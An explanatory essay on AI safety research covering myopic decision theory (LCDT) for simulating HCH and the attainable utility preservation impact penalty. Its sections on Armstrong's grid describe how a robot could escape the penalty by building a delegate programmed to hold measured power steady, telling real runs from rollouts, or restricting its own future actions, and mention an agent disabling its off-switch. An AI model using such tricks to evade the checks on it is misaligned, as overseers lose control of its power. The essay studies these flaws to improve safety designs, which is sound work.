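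For example, if the person will fly the kite two months from now, many events may happen between the fire and the flight. In the repaired model, the planner deduces those events from its fixed prediction about the person's options. Since it mostly expects the person to have a kite, it predicts that its attempt to burn the kite will fail. This removes the contradiction, and the planner no longer has a reason to start the fire.

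The drawback is that the planner predicts that almost none of its actions will have any effect, because most actions change somebody's options somehow. Collman isn't sure that the repair works, and he doesn't think it would make the agent avoid harmful side effects. For example, an agent that expects any fire it lights to go out has no reason to light one or to avoid lighting one.

The repair seems to confirm his argument, since it removes the inconsistency by making the agent believe it is nearly powerless. Collman had asked for an example in which an LCDT agent changes a person's options and still draws coherent conclusions about the result. Shimi replied that no such example exists and that LCDT doesn't need one, because simulating a process such as HCH doesn't require changing anybody's options. Collman answered that any action will change people's options to some extent, even if the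 task doesn't require it.

Both points can be true. A simulator uses electricity and memory that other people might have wanted, but small changes to people's options barely affect its score, which depends on how well its output matches the process it simulates. The inconsistency is therefore much less of a problem for a simulator than for an agent that works among people.

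## Agents that arise inside a simulation

Shimi and Hubinger intend LCDT for a system that never has to work among people. The system answers questions as HCH would, where HCH is an idealised person who can consult copies of themselves. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* treats this as a matching task, in which the agent scores 1 if its answer matches HCH's and 0 if it doesn't. If HCH would give one answer a quarter of the time and another three quarters of the time, the agent does best by always giving the second.

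In the causal model, the score depends on both HCH's answer and the agent's. The agent's answer doesn't affect HCH's, so LCDT has no links to cut and the agent chooses as a CDT agent would. Collman at first thought that the agent couldn't influence the score, because the score is downstream of another agent, but Hubinger corrected him. As with the rewired buttons, LCDT rules out only effects that pass through the other agent's decision. The agent can therefore still affect the score by bringing its own answer closer to HCH's, though it can't plan on changing HCH's answer.

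Hubinger thinks this also deals with the agent that deletes itself to save disk space. The only thing the imitator cares about and can affect without going through other agents is the gap between its next output and HCH's. HCH wouldn't delete itself, so an imitator that did would no longer match it.

HCH itself may plan years ahead, and the imitator then has to reason about those plans to predict HCH's next answer. But a defender of LCDT points out that the imitator has no stake in the plans. It won't change today's answer to make tomorrow's easier to predict, and it will give a deceptive answer only if HCH would. Collman replies that this moves the problem of deception into the simulation without solving it. Hubinger claims only that the imitator will be safe if HCH is safe and the system's model of HCH is reasonably accurate. He knows of no other decision theory for which that holds.

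He thinks LCDT makes it safe to put a lot of optimisation into simulating HCH, which would be dangerous with most decision theories. A good imitator needs that optimisation to work out how to simulate HCH efficiently and how to divide its computing power between different methods. Collman's main objection is about these choices.

### Adjusting a simulation that contains agents

HCH consists of people thinking and asking each other questions. Nobody can run it directly, so the system has to build a simulation that predicts its answers and then improve that simulation. Collman argues that an accurate simulation will eventually contain parts that count as agents. Most adjustments to the simulation will affect its output partly through those agents and partly through ordinary code. When the system considers an adjustment, LCDT makes it ignore the effects through agents and count only those through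 ordinary code, so it will usually be wrong about what the adjustment will do.

Suppose the simulation contains some labelled simulated people and an ordinary program that combines their answers. The computing budget is fixed, and under the system's prior, the system leaves this budget unchanged. The table uses invented figures to show the chance that the output matches HCH's.

| Choice | Actual chance of a match | Chance the LCDT system expects |
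|---|---|---|
| Leave the budget alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Move computing power to the simulated people | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Move computing power to the combining program | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The system gives the simulated people too little computing power, because it plans as if they would think equally well with less. It makes the same mistake as the agent that burned the kite, except that it damages its own work. Collman expects the same incoherence here. An adjustment could make some result 99% likely along a path without agents, while the system still assumed the equivalent of 50% along a path with an agent.

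The objection applies only to adjustments that the system itself chooses. If training produced the whole simulation, the LCDT system would only have to copy out the answer, which it could do well. But then LCDT would play no part in building the simulation, and most of the danger lies in building it. Collman can imagine LCDT as a useful wrapper around a simulation, but he doesn't see why a harmless simulation would be easier to find than a harmless agent.

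Shimi and Hubinger also expect that developers could understand such a system more easily than a network trained to behave like HCH, because it would have to model HCH explicitly. A commenter answers that the explicit model might have just three parts: the question, an opaque function that computes HCH's answer, and the output. A defender of LCDT thinks a competitive system would need a more detailed model, and that developers would at least know which part of the model represented the human. The commenter shares the intuition but can't find a principled reason for it.

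### Simulating agents by other means

Hubinger agreed that Collman's concern was real, but replied that it affects only a system that runs agents internally, and that having the goal of imitating an agent causes no problem. An LCDT system would try to simulate HCH "exclusively via non-agentic means".

The budget example shows why. Suppose the system could replace the simulated people with a statistical predictor of their answers, which the classification rule doesn't label and which gives a 0.75 chance of a match. Under LCDT, the system still estimates this option accurately, so it rates the predictor above every option in the table. A CDT system would keep the simulated people and give them more computing power. The door motor example has the same structure, except that the motor replaces a real person instead of a simulated one.

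Hubinger thinks the preference might be good, since a simulation without agents seems much safer than one with them. He also says it might be impossible to simulate an agent efficiently without creating one. In his view, the underlying difficulty is that the system has to break its own decision down into separate computations and identify which of these to label as agents. Every theory based on CDT has some version of this problem. He hopes finite factored sets, a possible replacement for causal graphs, will help.

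Collman doubts that simulating an agent by non-agentic means is a consistent idea. Let A(x) be what an agent does in situation x, and S(x) what a simulation of it does. If S(x) = A(x) for every situation in some set, then a test based only on behaviour in those situations must label both as agents or neither. He adds that requiring only approximate equality makes little difference in principle.

Either answer is bad for LCDT. If the rule labels both as agents, the system can't evaluate adjustments to its own simulation. If it labels neither, it doesn't label the people the simulation copies, and LCDT no longer protects them from manipulation. Earlier in the exchange, Collman argued that a rule isn't inclusive enough if it classifies an arbitrarily accurate simulation of HCH as agent-free.

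A rule could instead depend on the simulation's internal parts. Perhaps no single part is an agent, even though the whole behaves like one. Collman compares this with the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person produces fluent Chinese by following written rules without understanding any of it. The room as a whole still behaves like a Chinese speaker. If describing the simulation in terms of its parts excuses it, the same kind of description would seem to excuse manipulating a person.

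A reply to *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*, a related essay, similarly argues that if a system can design molecular machinery that has to work over a long period, something in the system is looking ahead. This holds even if the system is made of short-sighted parts, just as a computer can plan even though its transistors contain no models of the future.

The copying argument seems right about tests of behaviour, but it doesn't cover every possible test. A rule based on Kenton and colleagues' definition, which generally excludes policies that have stopped learning, could label a person as an agent but not a frozen copy of that person. The system could then adjust the copy with accurate estimates. But the rule would treat two things with the same behaviour differently, and someone would have to show that the difference between them is the one that matters for safety.

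### Copying only part of the behaviour

Collman also suggests a possible solution. The system may need to match HCH only on some inputs, and a function restricted to fewer inputs can have different properties from the full function. Being an agent might be one of the properties that differ. For example, a calculator matches an accountant on every sum, but we wouldn't call the calculator an agent.

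He later accepts that this could work when HCH is doing a narrow task, because only one solution without agents in it needs to exist. There may well be one for arithmetic or translation. It is much less clear that there is one for answering difficult questions that nobody foresaw, which is the work that makes HCH attractive. The simulation would have to break problems down, decide what to ask next and revise its conclusions, so it would be behaving like an agent on most of the inputs that anyone cares about.

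The restriction may also exclude people. Somebody selling train tickets behaves much like a ticket machine as long as customers only ask for tickets, so a rule based only on the inputs a component currently receives may fail to count the ticket seller as an agent. Designers would have to judge the simulation on a narrow set of inputs and people on a broad one, which requires already knowing which is which.

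In a later exchange, Hubinger said LCDT showed that specifying myopia is at most as hard as specifying agency. Collman still couldn't see how to get an HCH simulator that contained no agents and wasn't an agent itself. He thought LCDT removed the incentives it was meant to remove, but expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful".

### Agents as by-products

Suppose the rule is good, and the system does look for a simulation without agents. Collman accepts that an LCDT system then won't aim to create agents, but he doesn't accept that it won't create any.

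He imagines a system that adjusts its components in batches. An adjustment that usually makes components more useful may occasionally turn one into an agent. If an adjustment improves 999 components and turns the thousandth into an agent, the system will choose it for the 999 improvements. The system isn't trying to create an agent, but it has no reason to look for an adjustment that avoids creating one, because LCDT makes it plan as if its choice had no effect on what that agent does.

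Collman concludes that complete indifference to influencing something and reliably avoiding its creation "seem fundamentally incompatible". To avoid creating agents, a system must rank a plan lower when the plan is likely to produce one, so it has to consider its own effect on whether the agent exists. But the agent's decisions depend on whether it exists, and under LCDT the system treats those decisions as fixed.

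Designers could try to separate the two by adding a penalty for each new agent while leaving its decisions out of the calculation. The planning model would then have the kite problem, in which an agent that probably doesn't exist still makes its usual choices. Unlike plain LCDT, the penalty would also give the system an incentive to avoid the agent label, because a component that did an agent's work would score better if it weren't labelled as one.

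How much harm an accidental agent would do is a separate question. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines an argument it traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Predicting a human very well may require choosing what to pay attention to, and those choices serve the goal of accurate prediction. A part of the imitator that pursued this goal might notice that controlling the world's resources would help.

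Cohen and Hutter reply that such a subagent would have to believe that its actions affect the outside world, and that it probably never would. It might hold a model in which its actions affect only the computation it is part of, and nothing matters after the prediction comes out. Or it might hold one in which its actions change the state of a particular computer on Earth, and the effects may leak out from there. Both models fit everything it has seen, because computers are built so that a calculation has no visible outside effects before it finishes. The first model is much simpler, so the subagent should favour it and have no reason to search for a leak.

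They consider the objection that the subagent needs a detailed model of Earth anyway to predict humans, and that Earth includes the subagent's own computer. They reply that choosing between actions requires modeling what would happen under each one, including those the subagent won't take. A description of Earth covers only the actions that really happen, so connecting the alternatives to it adds complexity.

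This argument is decent for a subagent that cares only about prediction. It is less reassuring for a simulated person, who may care a great deal about what happens after they answer, and whose answer is supposed to reach the outside world. Holtman wonders whether the simulated humans in HCH might realise where they are and seek revenge on whoever put them there. Cohen and Hutter also argue that an imitator that seized control of humanity would be imitating poorly, because no human has ever done so. Their point is reassuring about copies of ordinary people, but less so about HCH, which is supposed to be far more capable than any of them.

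Even if every accidental agent were harmless, the system would still misjudge the adjustments that affected it.

### Keeping some of the links

Collman sketches a version of LCDT with numbered levels. A system at level n cuts its links to every agent except LCDT systems at levels above n. A level-1 system could build its simulation out of level-2 components and correctly predict how adjusting them would change their behaviour. It would still cut its links to people, who have no level. A level-2 component couldn't plan on influencing the level-1 system in return, so no two systems could each plan on manipulating the other. Collman hopes the guarantee against deception would pass from each level to the next.

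The components would have to be LCDT systems, but the people in HCH are not. Shimi and Hubinger rejected another variant, "symmetric" CDT, for a similar reason. Its agent also plans as if no other agent could influence anybody, which they say clearly fails for HCH, where people rely on each other's answers. With the levels, a component can consider how its question will affect a helper one level up, but the helper must ignore how its answer affects the component that asked. A helper could still work under this restriction if its only goal were to match what a person would say, but not if it were a faithful copy of a person who answers in order to be useful.

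The classification rule would also have to recognise which decision procedure an agent uses and at what level, as well as whether it is an agent. If the rule mistook a person for a level-2 component, the level-1 system could again benefit from influencing that person.

Collman says that the idea probably doesn't work, and that even if it did, it wouldn't cover agents that arise as by-products. An agent that arises by accident has no level, because nothing made it an LCDT system. The level-1 system would have to cut its links to that agent, as it does for a person, and would again misjudge its adjustments.

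## A robot that builds a delegate to escape an impact penalty

Delegates also cause problems for penalties on power. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a well-known penalty of this kind, attainable utility preservation (AUP). Designers often leave things they care about out of a reward function, and an agent that optimises an incomplete reward may do irreversible damage.

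AUP's penalty for taking action a in situation s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and each i is an auxiliary goal. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent never has to pursue these goals. They only measure what it is able to do.

The experiments used randomly generated auxiliary goals. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Alex Turner said the hope was that an agent that keeps its ability to do many random things would probably also keep its ability to do the right thing, even though nobody has told it what that is. In one test, the agent could shove a box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer path around it. On a set of such tasks, AUP did at least as well as relative reachability, an earlier penalty on making states of the world harder to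 reach. But as the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out, an agent in these small worlds can't build powerful machines to do its bidding, so the results provide little evidence about delegates.

The term Qᵢ(s, ∅) is a stepwise baseline, which means that each turn the agent compares its action with doing nothing for that turn. Designers can instead use an inaction baseline, which compares the present with how things would be if the agent had done nothing from the start.

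Both baselines also have faults unrelated to delegates. Filan describes an agent that opens a door on its way out, letting in a wind that will break a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing now means a broken vase, so closing the door counts as a change and is penalized. The inaction baseline has the opposite fault, because it gives the agent a reason to undo its effects, even good ones. An agent that had cured cancer could lower its penalty by killing as many people as cancer would have killed.

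Filan suggested that designers might distinguish effects caused by agents, such as people, from effects caused by things like the wind. Turner expected this to get messy and to leave edge cases for a system to exploit.

### Armstrong's grid

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong examined how AUP works when a robot on a grid can build another robot. The first robot gets a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button, discounted by a factor of γ for each turn of delay.

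A red button supplies the only auxiliary goal, worth 1 the first time any robot steps on it. The robot has no wish to press it. The red button stands in for some dangerous ability that the designers don't want the robot to gain. If the robot is d moves away and goes straight there, the red goal is worth

V = γᵈ.

It starts eight moves away. With a discount factor of 0.9, which is an illustrative choice, its starting value is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

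A short corridor leads to the blue button in 9 turns but passes beside the red one. A winding corridor takes 28 turns and stays at least eight moves from the red button. A one-way door just before the blue button stops the robot from doubling back to the red one. The short route is worth 0.9⁹, or 0.39, before any penalty, and the long route is worth 0.05.

Within the robot's reach are three parts that it can assemble into a second robot with the same abilities as its own.

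### Comparing each action with a pause

Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, because the two terms in the penalty are then identical. The robot could therefore be penalized only for building the delegate. Once the delegate exists, the robot can stand still forever without penalty, whatever the delegate does.

The robot doesn't need to move while it builds the delegate, so it remains eight moves from the red button and its value stays at 0.43. It risks a penalty when it switches the delegate on, because the value would change if the delegate could reach the red button sooner than the robot or block the robot's way.

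Armstrong's solution is a two-line program that makes the delegate do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the robot wanted. If the robot set off for the red button, the delegate would start too late to overtake it. This works even for a button right beside the delegate, because the robot needs one turn to finish the delegate, the delegate would need another to step onto the button, and the robot could get there itself in two turns. So the delegate changes no measured value.

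Turner had argued in an earlier exchange that a successor outside an agent's control must either hinder the agent's other goals or help with them, and that AUP would penalize both. Armstrong's delegate is designed to avoid both penalties. In general, the robot can program it to help or hinder any attempt to press the red button by exactly the amount that leaves the value unchanged. Since the robot never makes the attempt, the delegate never has to act on this programming.

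In this grid the delegate gains only a shorter walk, but Armstrong's earlier post *Appendix* describes a case where it gains much more. Squares in the corridor's alcoves permanently give any robot the power to teleport, and the red button can be reached only by teleporting. Under a heavy penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor so that it always stays two moves from the nearest of these squares. If it can build a delegate, it builds one and stops. The delegate walks into an alcove, gains the power to teleport and uses it to reach the blue button.

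The teleporting delegate can also hold the robot's measured power steady from then on. If the penalty covers only gains in power, the delegate can take the robot apart, with the robot's help. If the penalty also covers losses, the delegate can commit to teleporting the robot to the red button in two turns if the robot ever asks. In the comments, Turner accepted that an agent could make the formal measure of its power stop matching its real power, and called this the main open challenge in impact measurement.

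### Looking further ahead

A one-turn comparison also misses delayed effects, such as a vase placed on a conveyor belt that will smash it in five turns. Designers can detect this damage by using rollouts, which compare the two situations after the agent has followed a fixed policy in both for several more turns.

The robot can also get around a rollout, but it has to give the delegate a different program, because the two idle turns would end within the comparison. As long as the robot follows the rollout policy, the delegate preserves the robot's ability to reach the red button. If the robot ever does anything else, the delegate is immediately free to act.

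Suppose the rollout policy is to walk in circles. In every comparison, the imagined robot walks in circles and the delegate does nothing that would be penalized, so the penalty is zero. The real robot stands still, so the delegate can tell that it is not in a rollout.

This trick fails if the rollout policy is to do nothing. The imagined robot and the real one then behave the same way, so the delegate can't tell them apart and has to go on preserving the robot's ability. A commenter found this problem in an earlier draft, in which the robot would release the delegate by spinning on the spot. Spinning and then waiting leads to a different future from just waiting, so the robot would be penalized for the spin. Armstrong corrected the essay and now says designers should use the same policy for the baseline and the rollouts. If the robot stands still for good, this amounts to an inaction baseline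 from the moment it finishes the delegate.

### Comparing with a robot that never moved

Nothing happens in this world unless the robot acts, so the inaction baseline stays at 0.43 throughout. Armstrong first considers a penalty on gains in power alone:

D = max(0, V − γ⁸).

The robot now incurs a penalty on every turn it spends fewer than eight moves from the red button, even if it stands still. The penalty is 0.23 at four moves and 0.47 at one move. Each step changes the distance by at most one, so a robot taking the short corridor has to pass through every distance from seven down to one. These penalties add up to about 1.7 before discounting. Taking the short route instead of the long one gains about 0.34, so a penalty weight of 1 is enough to keep the robot out of the corridor.

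| Situation | Value of the red goal to the robot | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Robot at its starting place | 0.43 | 0 |
| Robot one move from the red button | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Robot at start, independent delegate one move from the button | 0.43 | 0 |
| Robot at start, obedient delegate one move from the button | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The independent delegate adds no penalty because V is calculated assuming only that the *robot* goes for the red button, and the robot is still eight moves away.

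If building the delegate takes five turns, it reaches the blue button on turn 14 and the robot's reward is worth 0.23, more than four times what the robot would get by taking the long corridor. Building is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns. Without the one-way door, the end of the long corridor would also be too close to the red button, so the robot would incur a penalty on either route. A delegate could then press the blue button with a smaller penalty than the robot would incur by any path.

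### Giving up control

As the last row of the table shows, the delegate escapes the penalty only if it would ignore the robot shouting "go south!"

The robot assembles the delegate without legs and attaches them last. It hardwires the program early, because a nearly finished delegate that the robot could still reprogram might count as extra power. Under this program, the delegate does nothing until it sees that the robot is not heading for the red button.

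A commenter objected that this looks circular, because the robot's best route to the red button depends on what the delegate does, and the delegate's behaviour depends on whether the robot is taking the best route. Armstrong replied that the delegate doesn't need to work any of this out. If it is programmed to get out of the way whenever the robot moves towards the red button, walking there is always the robot's best route, and any other action shows that the robot isn't trying to reach the button.

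The penalty still constrains the delegate. Suppose the red button lies in the middle of the short corridor, so that any robot going that way has to step on it. As the delegate approaches, the robot can get the red button pressed simply by waiting. The robot's value for pressing the button therefore climbs towards 1, and it incurs a large penalty. It would do better to send the delegate the long way round.

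Armstrong makes the difference clearer by changing the red goal so that it is satisfied only if a robot stays on the button for an odd number of turns. A delegate with a fixed program can now cross safely by pausing for one extra turn. The robot itself can't, because V is calculated as if the robot would use its position to satisfy the red goal, which rules out the extra turn. Under the penalty, the robot must not be *able* to satisfy the goal, while the delegate must only not actually satisfy it. Armstrong compares the weaker rule to an older proposal called twenty billion questions, which limits how much a long list of facts about the world may change.

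These results follow from a short general argument. Let v(π, ρ) be the value of the red goal when the robot follows policy π and the delegate follows policy ρ. The delegate's program makes its behaviour depend on the robot's, so write ρ = σ(π). AUP measures

M = max over π of v(π, σ(π)),

while the power of the two robots acting together is

P = max over π and ρ of v(π, ρ).

The programmed response σ(π) is only one of the policies the delegate could have followed, so P is at least as large as M, and keeping M low does not keep P low. But the pair's actual behaviour is worth at most M, because M is the maximum over a set of cases that includes it. A limit on M therefore still limits what happens to the red goal, which is why the delegate can walk past the button but not over it.

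With many auxiliary goals, the delegate has to respect many such limits at once. Armstrong thinks a capable system could still manage this, since he found workable programs himself. The system would also have many more options than a robot on a grid, and the delegate would only need to reduce the penalty, not remove it.

### Why a limit on losing power survives

The same inequality helps if the designers want to stop the robot from becoming too weak. When P is at least as large as M, keeping M high also keeps P high.

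In Armstrong's example, the parts for building the delegate include no legs, so the robot has to give it its own. The red button is now 15 moves away, which makes it worth 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21, to the robot. Without legs the robot can't reach the button, so that value falls to zero and the robot incurs a penalty of 0.21 each turn. An independent delegate can't fix this. If the delegate doesn't press the button, the robot has no way to get it pressed. If the delegate does press it, no more reward is available from the red goal, so the robot's value for that goal is zero from then on.

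An obedient delegate does fix the problem. The robot can order the delegate onto the red button at any time, so the robot's value stays high, and it can send the delegate to the blue button instead. But then the robot hasn't really lost any power, so the penalty has worked.

The full AUP penalty covers both gains and losses, so to avoid it the robot needs a delegate that obeys just enough to cause neither. In one version, the robot starts eight moves from the red button and gives up its only legs. The delegate must then stay within eight squares of the button and go there when ordered, but always take eight turns to arrive. Armstrong compares this to someone who spends all their cash but keeps a bank card, so they never have much cash on them but could always get more.

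Relative reachability penalises only losses, meaning states of the world that become harder for the agent to reach. Armstrong concludes in *Subagents and impact measures* that delegates therefore undermine the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability. A commenter adds that both measures have the same formal problem with delegates, but that it does less harm to relative reachability because that measure is meant to let the agent keep its power. Relative reachability's advantage also depends on the inaction baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot can escape penalties on losses too, by building a delegate and then doing nothing.

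This result is awkward for anyone worried about powerful AI, because the half of AUP that still works only stops a system from becoming weak. Armstrong said he was surprised that even this half worked.

### A robot that will not turn and a rock that cannot

The obvious fix is to add the delegate's power to the penalty. When the delegate stands beside the red button, it could go south, and the robot could have programmed it to do so. The robot's penalty should therefore be 0.47, as it would be if the robot stood there itself.

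To do this, designers have to say what counts as a delegate and what the delegate could have done. Armstrong replaces the delegate with a boulder that rolls down the short corridor and past the red button. The boulder's momentum fixes its path, so it makes no sense to suppose that it "decided" to go south. But the delegate's program fixes its path just as firmly, and the program runs on a machine that obeys the same physics.

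The robot could have programmed the delegate differently, but that doesn't distinguish the delegate from a boulder, which the robot could also have pushed in a different direction. Flexibility looks like a more promising test, since most robots would walk around an obstacle that a boulder would hit. But the job needs hardly any flexibility. If designers counted only flexible machines as delegates, the robot would build a machine that takes a fixed number of steps east and stops. An LCDT agent likewise prefers machines that its classification rule doesn't label as agents.

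Designers could instead penalize the robot for everything it sets in motion. They would then have to decide how much of what people do in response counts as the robot's impact. One commenter on Armstrong's essay thought AUP has this loophole because it doesn't distinguish between people and delegates. The commenter gave the example of two parents whose son breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including the son's age, and people settle such cases with a complicated set of conventions. The commenter concluded that a robust penalty would need to encode a good deal about the environment. Turner disagreed and called responsibility a red herring. He thought a simple measure could work if it measured the right thing.

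### Escaping without a delegate

Armstrong argues that the delegate isn't essential. The penalty depends on what the robot could do in future, so the robot can lower it by restricting its own future actions. Building a delegate is only one way to do this.

The robot could also make itself unable to turn while walking and go down the short corridor itself. Its value never rises above 0.43, and the restriction doesn't hinder it because it was going straight ahead anyway.

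People also restrict their future actions. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to be tempted to steer towards the Sirens. But the robot never wants to go to the red button, as Armstrong points out in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. It gives up only actions that it would never have taken, and it does so because the penalty counts them.

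In a follow-up, Armstrong traced the incentive to the maximisation inside the penalty, which measures how well the robot would do if it chose its best policy for the red goal. A penalty that didn't optimise over the robot's own actions would largely avoid the problem, but it would be hard to call that a penalty on power, since power in this sense is what the robot could do if it tried.

A commenter on the follow-up noticed that a restriction lowers the penalty only if the penalty calculation takes it into account. The robot therefore has a reason to signal how it will behave. In the extreme case, it would announce that it will always take the lowest-penalty path to its goal. If the calculation treated this announcement as true, it would remove every high-penalty action from the robot's possible actions, and the penalty would disappear.

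The robot that can't turn is not obviously a failure, because it has lost its access to the red button, which was what the designers were worried about. But if the auxiliary goals are only samples of a much broader concern, a system could block its own path to each sampled goal and keep its access to everything else.

In Armstrong's most extreme version, the robot builds a delegate around itself like a box. The robot never speaks, and the delegate promises to obey it only in circumstances that will never arise, which keeps the robot's measured power at the required level. The delegate is in effect the same system with fewer restrictions.

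### Turner's reply

A few days after Armstrong's essay, Turner agreed that auxiliary goals leave loopholes and gave his own example. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, a reasonable proxy for power. The agent could build a machine that watches the agent and holds it back whenever it seems to be pursuing survival. The agent could then gain as much power as it liked without its measured ability to survive ever rising.

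His answer was to drop the separate auxiliary goals and penalise the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. He argued that agents mostly want power to achieve their goals, so an agent that gains nothing from becoming better able to do so has no reason to seek power. The agent also can't use the same trick, because blocking its path to its own goal would stop it from achieving that goal.

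The argument rests on an inequality. Let R be the agent's ordinary reward and R_AUP the reward after the penalty. The penalty is never negative, so every policy earns at least as much R as R_AUP. The best achievable totals from any situation s must then satisfy

V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s).

If designers can keep V_R low, V_AUP has to stay low too. They also know R, because they wrote it, whereas they could only guess at a good set of auxiliary goals.

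Turner then adjusted the formula so that the agent wouldn't pay for reward it receives immediately, or for losing power. The final version charges

λ · max(0, V_R after a − V_R after ∅) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅)),

where λ is the weight of the penalty and the values in the numerator are expected values. The denominator is what the agent would lose by pausing for a turn. It stops the penalty from fading away when the agent is already so capable that further gains look small. Turner tried this in one small world where the agent can disable its off-switch. Under the older formula, the agent disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. Under the new one, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

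### Whether the reply covers a delegate

The new penalty handles delegates much better in one respect. Designers no longer have to identify delegates or decide what they might have done, because the penalty counts anything that is about to deliver the reward. The blue button gives the reward whichever robot presses it, so a delegate standing next to that button raises V_R for the robot at home. A boulder heading for the button would also raise V_R if the reward counted presses by boulders.

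But the penalty also applies to ordinary progress. Suppose the robot is nine moves from the blue button, with the same discount of 0.9. Each step towards the button makes the reward one turn closer than it would be after a pause, and Turner's formula gives a penalty of 1.11λ for this. The last step has no penalty, because the reward arrives at once and no future value remains. Over the whole walk, the discounted penalties add up to about 5.7λ, while the discounted reward is 0.39. The robot therefore walks straight down the short corridor if λ is below about 0.07, and otherwise doesn't walk.

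Victoria Krakovna, who works on the same kind of penalty, made this criticism in general terms. She thought such a penalty works directly against the reward, so that, depending on λ, the agent will either do nothing or simply optimise its reward. Turner accepted that it was strange to penalise an agent for moving towards its objective.

Suppose the robot can build a delegate in five turns, and the delegate also needs nine turns to reach the blue button. While the robot is building, its quickest way to the reward is still to walk. That takes nine turns whether it has just added a part or paused, so V_R is the same in both cases and the robot incurs no penalty. Switching on the delegate doesn't change V_R either, since the delegate is no faster than the robot. After that the robot stands still, which never incurs a penalty.

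| λ | Value of walking | Value of building a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | −0.18 | 0.23 |

The robot builds the delegate whenever λ is above about 0.03. As the delegate approaches the blue button, V_R climbs from 0.39 to 0.90. The penalty formula counts this progress equally in the future where the robot acts and the future where it pauses, so the two cancel and the robot is never penalized. Turner's inequality, V_AUP ≤ V_R, still holds at every step, but the penalty has not kept V_R down as intended.

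This example relies on walking being at least as fast as using the delegate. If the delegate were the best way to get the reward, each turn of building would bring the reward closer, and the robot would incur a penalty. Armstrong's answer to Turner deals with that case, using a problem that another commenter had found first. Suppose the delegate takes N turns to build. If the robot finishes in N turns, the delegate holds both of them back for one turn and then pursues the reward. If the robot pauses once and finishes in N + 1 turns, the delegate pursues the reward immediately. The reward arrives at the same time either way, so continuing to build never looks better than pausing, and the robot incurs no penalty.

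Combining Turner's idea with the inaction baseline would penalize the robot for using a delegate. A delegate one move from the blue button gives V_R = 0.90, compared with 0.39 if the robot had never acted, and the difference of 0.51 counts as a gain in power. But the robot would receive the same penalty for walking to that position itself. The combination removes the advantage of using a delegate by heavily penalizing every way of reaching the goal.

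Any power unrelated to R also escapes the new penalty. Krakovna imagines an AI that earns reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, because that would make it better at its job, but not from letting a virus escape, as long as the resulting pandemic didn't help it design more. A delegate could likewise hold a lot of power over people without making R any easier to achieve. The random goals in the original AUP gave it at least some chance of penalizing such power.

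### What became of the idea

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the underlying instruction made sense. He argued that optimising for something over time mostly consists of getting into a position to obtain more of it later. Turner replied with the example of a factory manager who has to make a lot of paperclips this month and will be fired for increasing production capacity. Shah answered that the example works only because people already have some idea of what "production capacity" covers. He wasn't sure whether it would include repairing a broken machine, making the staff work longer hours or switching to a better source of steel.

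Shah's objection applies to the formula as well as the factory, because V_R rises whether the robot gains an ability or just gets closer to its goal.

Turner largely accepted Armstrong's diagnosis that an agent can undermine AUP by restricting its own future actions, and wondered whether another design would remove the incentive. He was fairly hopeful at the time, because people had announced several fatal problems with AUP before and most had turned out to be fixable design choices. Armstrong hoped that AUP could work for superintelligent systems but expected that it wouldn't. He suspected that all impact measures fail for the same reason, but couldn't say exactly what it was.

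Turner later became less hopeful. About a year after his reply, he wrote that penalising an agent's gains on its own goal was probably worse than penalising its average gains across many goals. Averaging across many goals, however, brings back the auxiliary goals that Armstrong's delegate exploits. On AXRP in 2021, Turner said he leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to stop an agent from wanting to take power within a utility-maximisation framework, though he still saw some chance of finding a suitable measure.

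He has since added a warning to the reply that it treats reward functions as if they specified an AI system's goals. He now considers this a misconception, because rewards shape a system's behaviour in training without necessarily becoming what it pursues. Armstrong assumes that his robot maximises reward minus penalty. A system trained with the same penalty might not try to minimise it. It would then have less reason to build the delegate, but designers also couldn't count on the penalty to restrain it.

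## A causal test for agents, and what happens when a policy is frozen

Armstrong's boulder and delegate both follow a path the robot fixed in advance, so watching them cross the grid doesn't show which is an agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest asking what each would have done in a different world. By their definition, agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently.

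They compare a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. The rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

LCDT needs a list of agents before it can cut anything, and this definition offers a way to produce the list by experiment.

### The mouse on the ice

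In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it.

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30. In general, going right changes the probability by (2p − 1)(2q − 1) compared with going left, so the mouse should go right when p and q are both above one half or both below it.

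| Moves as intended (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Value of right | Value of left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

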